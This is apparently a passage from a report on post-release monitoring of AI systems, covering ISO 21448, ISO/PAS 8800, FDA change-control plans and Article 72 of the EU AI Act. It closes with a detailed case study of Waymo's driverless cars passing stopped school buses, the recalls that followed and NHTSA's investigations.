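ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, for instance because a camera system cannot recognise a sidewalk under snow. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers can collect training data, change the design or restrict where the car may drive. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because developers must first find them, through analysis and varied driving. Developers then have to argue that the scenarios still unknown are rare enough.

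The 3/n rule can support that last step by giving an upper bound on how often all the unknown hazards together cause a failure, without identifying any of them. Monitoring after release then identifies some of them. Developers also share lists of known hazards, such as exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which covers cars, trains and aircraft.

A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it covers a model's development and use, from the choice of training data through design and testing to operation. Both standards expect developers to monitor performance after release and manage changes in the inputs. Developers must also review the safety assumptions whenever they update the model or its configuration.

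Their own example is a neural network that replaces the sensor that measures the rotor's position in an electric motor. They tested it on a motor that runs at up to 6,000 revolutions per minute, and note that using it in a higher-performance motor would require retraining and validation. Speed is easy to measure, so a limit on speed is much easier to enforce than one that depends on recognising dusk.

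A safety case is a structured argument that links each claim about a system's safety to its evidence. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, argue that developers must keep revising this argument after release, because some uncertainties remain and new ones emerge. They distinguish doubts about the context, the evidence and the reasoning that connects evidence to claim. If the evidence is a clean driving record, for example, these doubts could be whether the streets were typical, whether every failure was noticed and whether past encounters are a fair guide to future ones.

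A longer record tightens the statistical limit but does not resolve any of those questions. Burton and Herd use a ranking of uncertainty that places confidence intervals near the bottom, below doubts about whether the evidence is complete and, higher still, doubts about whether anyone understands how the system and its surroundings work. A safety case that reports only "below 1 in 1,000" omits these higher levels. Revising the safety case after release is the only way to include hazards that were unknown when it was written, but the argument does not establish how often to revise it or what evidence should lead to withdrawing a system.

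### Two legal schemes

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the maker seek approval for certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker has to describe the changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. An update that follows the plan needs no new application.

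For example, a company might plan to retrain a pneumonia detector on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the current one on a fixed test set. Such a plan removes some of the delay that can make scheduled retraining lapse, as it did in Dasari's simulations. But a plan can only cover changes the company can describe beforehand, so it suits known gaps. A company that discovers an unexpected failure may have to apply again to fix it, and the fixed test set may not contain the cases that caused the failure.

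Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime. The provider must collect and analyse performance data, in proportion to the risk, and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. Organisations that use the system must also monitor its operation and pass relevant information to the provider.

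Under a July 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws regulate. Article 72 does not cover cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle rules.

### Findings or paperwork?

The Mayo Clinic's experience supports such duties. Its own committee required a yearly review, which found a pattern that individual crash reports had not revealed. A duty also forces someone to set aside time for work that is easy to postpone while a system seems to be running well. Documents are useful in themselves if they record which version ran when, because an investigator needs that information to connect a rise in complaints to an update. In 2025, Anthropic noticed the rise in online complaints but had no clear way to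 link them to its recent changes.

A sceptic would expect organisations to produce only what the rule requires, which may be a plan and a yearly report. Reviewers also find the kinds of problem they look for. The Duke system, for example, went through four months of security and governance review before its wider release. The security reviewers tested whether data could leak between patients and found weaknesses in the access controls and audit logs, which the developers then fixed. These findings concerned security. Separate evaluations tested whether the answers were correct, but the published results after launch do not include a new check of correctness.

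Article 72 gives providers a lot of freedom over what to look for, with no set number of cases to check, maximum wait for true answers or list of groups to report on separately. No single number would suit both a hiring tool and a lift. But a provider could satisfy much of the text by counting complaints. According to the chest X-ray paper, reports of harm will probably be too rare to rely on, because people seldom file them for medical devices. A rule requiring providers to re-check random cases, and to report how many they checked and the resulting upper limit on the error rate, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

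Limited access to outcomes is another obstacle. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* makes developers responsible for tracking drift and adopting organisations responsible for checking safety in clinical work, and notes that separate data stores may limit what either can see. The researchers in Bern found the problem with old lactate tests by combining the model's scores with test times and patients' later outcomes. A manufacturer that received only the scores would have seen the risk estimates fall and might have mistaken this for an improvement.

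## A case followed through: Waymo's driverless cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a stopped school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Austin and several other American cities. In autumn 2025 its cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and a year later NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, is still asking whether the company's fix worked. Any developer of driverless cars in the US knows about this hazard. The failure is also better documented than most failures of systems in use, because there are public letters, camera footage and recall filings about it.

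### From one video in Atlanta to nineteen in Austin

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down its left side past the extended stop arm. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

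NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the regulator considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to review footage from its own buses, all of which carry cameras that record passing vehicles. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, a district police official says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had recorded violations since the first week of classes in August, and the district had been mailing tickets to Waymo as the cars' registered owner. Each ticket was a correct label for one failure, but the district didn't look at them together until the Atlanta video went viral.

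| By | Violations recorded in Austin | State of Waymo's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 12 | Not yet released |
| November 14 | 19 | Reaching cars since November 5 |
| December 1 | 20 | On all cars since November 17 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | On all cars |

On November 20, the district's lawyers complained to Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that five violations had occurred after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said it had updated its software. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo declined the lawyers' demand that it take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

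Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix because some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 videos to November 14, three days before the update had reached every car. The December 1 violation is much stronger evidence. The bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before the car passed it, the district's police chief told Fox Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*.

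The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to mid-November and five more in the eight weeks after the fix was complete. If about three of those eight weeks were school holidays, the old rate would have meant seven or eight violations in the other five. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the count up to mid-January is compatible with no improvement and also with a fix that halved the rate.

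### The cause Waymo found

On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused service, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall eight days later. Because the company owns all the cars and had already updated them, it had to file a report with the regulator but didn't have to bring any cars into a garage.

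Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the failure to a change in how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The change came in a software release dated August 20, which reached most cars in mid-September. The cars had long been designed to clear the way for priority vehicles, including public and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

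The failure came from combining the clearing feature with the new predictions. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new predictions may well have been better on average. Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, but all of those miles were driven with the old predictions.

Waymo's monitoring flagged an event on September 22 in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. This may have been the Atlanta incident, which happened the same day. In October, engineers investigating a rise in the rate of such events found the cause. Waymo updated the first cars about six weeks after the first known event and the last cars about eight weeks after it. The new software no longer ranks clearing the way above standing still for a bus with active signals. It also includes "other enhancements" around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

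This explanation covers only some of the violations in Austin. Waymo connected 12 citations to the fault, all dated between September 25 and November 14. The district had recorded 19 violations by then, so unless some of those never led to a citation, at least seven had another cause. The violations in August also came before most cars had the new release. Education Week (2026) counts nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, some of which may also have come before the release.

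The footage also suggests that Waymo's explanation doesn't cover every case. In some of the videos that NewsNation describes, the car stops and then drives on, which fits Waymo's account that its software judged the waiting car to be in the way. In others, the car doesn't stop for the bus at all, or it passes the first stop arm and halts abruptly beside the bus before passing the second. Waymo's account can hardly explain the cars that never stopped, since they weren't waiting.

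### Seven buses in four hours

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. The district's head of transport said Waymo "had another two or three violations" afterwards.

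Waymo said the session collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and that it was reviewing the results, according to a statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Light patterns matter for recognising that a bus's signals are on but have little to do with how the software determines whether the car is blocking the bus, so Waymo seems to have suspected a problem with perception as well. Its chief safety officer later told a Senate hearing that the company was developing fixes and had already added some to its software, The Verge reports.

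Targeted data like this is usually more useful than the same amount of data from ordinary driving. Four hours with two cars can produce many images, but they show only seven of the district's 519 buses, all in one place. Parking-lot recordings are also unlikely to include oncoming traffic, a bus half hidden behind a truck, or children stepping off a kerb.

Cars that passed buses later in December were probably not running anything Waymo had learned from the session, since the November fix had taken weeks to develop and another 12 days to reach every car. The violations that followed the session therefore do not show that the recordings were useless. Waymo has not published when software based on the recordings went into use, or whether it trained a model on them or only tested one with them. Both facts are needed to judge the data collection.

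### A car that asked, and a person who answered wrongly

At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The weather was clear. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, reconstructed what happened from video.

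An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. While it was stopped, four human drivers passed the bus. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

Until the person answered, the car had used a safe fallback, as Weiss and Tonella recommend. The fallback then failed because the person gave the wrong answer and nothing checked it before the car acted on it. When a monitor hands difficult cases to people, it can't be more reliable on those cases than they are.

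The model failed too. It needed help to recognise a school bus in daylight with its lights flashing, and the system let a single word outweigh whatever its own sensors were showing. Suppose a car's software puts the probability that the signals are active at 90%, and remote agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.98}\approx 0.16$$

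With a one-in-six chance that children are boarding, the car should keep waiting or ask a second agent, since waiting causes only a short delay. The wording of the question may also have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off, and an agent who is wrong about either gives the same answer.

The NTSB has not yet determined a cause or published what the agent could see or for how long. Its inquiry also covers other Austin incidents, including one on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on March 25. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 at the earliest.

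### Most incidents came after the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts this at nearly three quarters of the cars the company owns. The regulator says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

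NHTSA keeps the total behind its "most" confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the public figures. In Austin, 19 of the 24 violations known by mid-January came before the fix was complete. For most of the district's violations to have come after it, there would have to be at least 15 more later ones. Either NHTSA left out many of the early violations (its public summary lists only eight citations from Austin), or it knows of many later ones that are not public.

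The fix may have helped even if most of the violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only two months before the fix, while the period since then covers most of a school year, so violations could have become much rarer per week and still have outnumbered the earlier ones. But the count makes it hard to argue that the fault Waymo repaired was the main reason its cars passed stopped school buses.

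### Waymo's defence

Waymo says it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. If that record is complete, it is good evidence of a real improvement. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November. By the 3/n rule, no citations in 20 weeks puts the upper limit at about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in Austin the previous autumn.

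The statement is about citations, however, and a car can pass a bus without getting one. The September event that Waymo's monitoring flagged did not lead to a citation. Austin has a camera on every bus, but in a city without bus cameras, a citation depends on somebody seeing the car and reporting it. A clean record could also result from a change in where the cars drive at school hours, which would protect children just as well but leave it unclear whether the software had improved. The March 25 passing either happened just before the period Waymo means or did not lead to a citation.

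Waymo says its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). None of the incidents at school buses had involved a collision as of January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). These are serious points in the cars' favour, but the crash figures average over all driving, and encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of it.

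Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That is a low standard, since the Austin district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and early December 2025. Waymo received 19 or 20 of them, about 0.3%. Its cars did better than people only if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and no public data show whether they did.

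The closest thing to a count of encounters is a remark, reported by Education Week, that Waymo's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If the figure were 3,000 a week, there would have been 39,000 encounters over the 13 weeks to mid-November, and the 19 violations in Austin would be about one in 2,000. But the 39,000 would cover every city, and may include buses that weren't stopped. If only one encounter in 20 was with a stopped bus in Austin, the failure rate there was about one in 100.

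In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the right number when it told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. However, it let the company request confidential treatment for its answers. In a separate investigation, about a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, the incident counts are blank in the public copy of Waymo's answers.

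### Perception, planning or procedure

The public evidence suggests at least three kinds of failure, and each would need a different remedy.

| What the car did | Likely fault | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, then moved to clear the way for the bus | Prediction and planning | A change in priorities, which Waymo made |
| Drove past without stopping | Perhaps perception | Recordings of more buses, lights and viewpoints |
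| Stopped, asked, and followed a wrong answer | Perception and procedure | The same recordings, plus a second check on the answer |

Only the first row is based on a cause that Waymo has stated. For the second, the car might also have recognised the bus but planned badly, or recognised it too late to stop. If the fault was in planning, more images of school buses would not have helped.

The information NHTSA requested could separate these cases. The regulator asked for a video of each incident alongside the paths the car planned and the movements it predicted for other road users, with more views of what it perceived if those don't explain its decision. If the software had marked the signals as active when the car moved off, the fault lay in planning; if it hadn't, more training data might fix the problem. NHTSA also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020 and for the role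 of remote assistance, so it may already know much of what outsiders can't tell, including whether Waymo retrained anything.

### What Waymo did about construction zones

Waymo handled another failure differently. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes this to software that put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

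As with the buses, the first repair did not cover the next version of the problem, but this time Waymo restricted freeway driving the following day, before it knew the cause. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the regulator's recall acknowledgement, confirms that the restriction was in place while Waymo was still developing the remedy. Waymo began updating the 3,871 affected vehicles on June 16 and returning cars to freeways on June 25, so the restriction lasted a little over five weeks. It had responded similarly in the spring, when its cars had driven into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy for that problem.

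A restriction like this works even if nobody understands the fault. The Austin district's request would have been at least as easy to carry out as keeping cars off freeways, because it depended only on school hours. But it would have cost Waymo more, because taxis barred only from freeways can still earn money on other streets, whereas the district wanted them off every street for more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. Waymo could perhaps have avoided just the streets with school bus stops during those hours, but there is no public record of either side proposing this.
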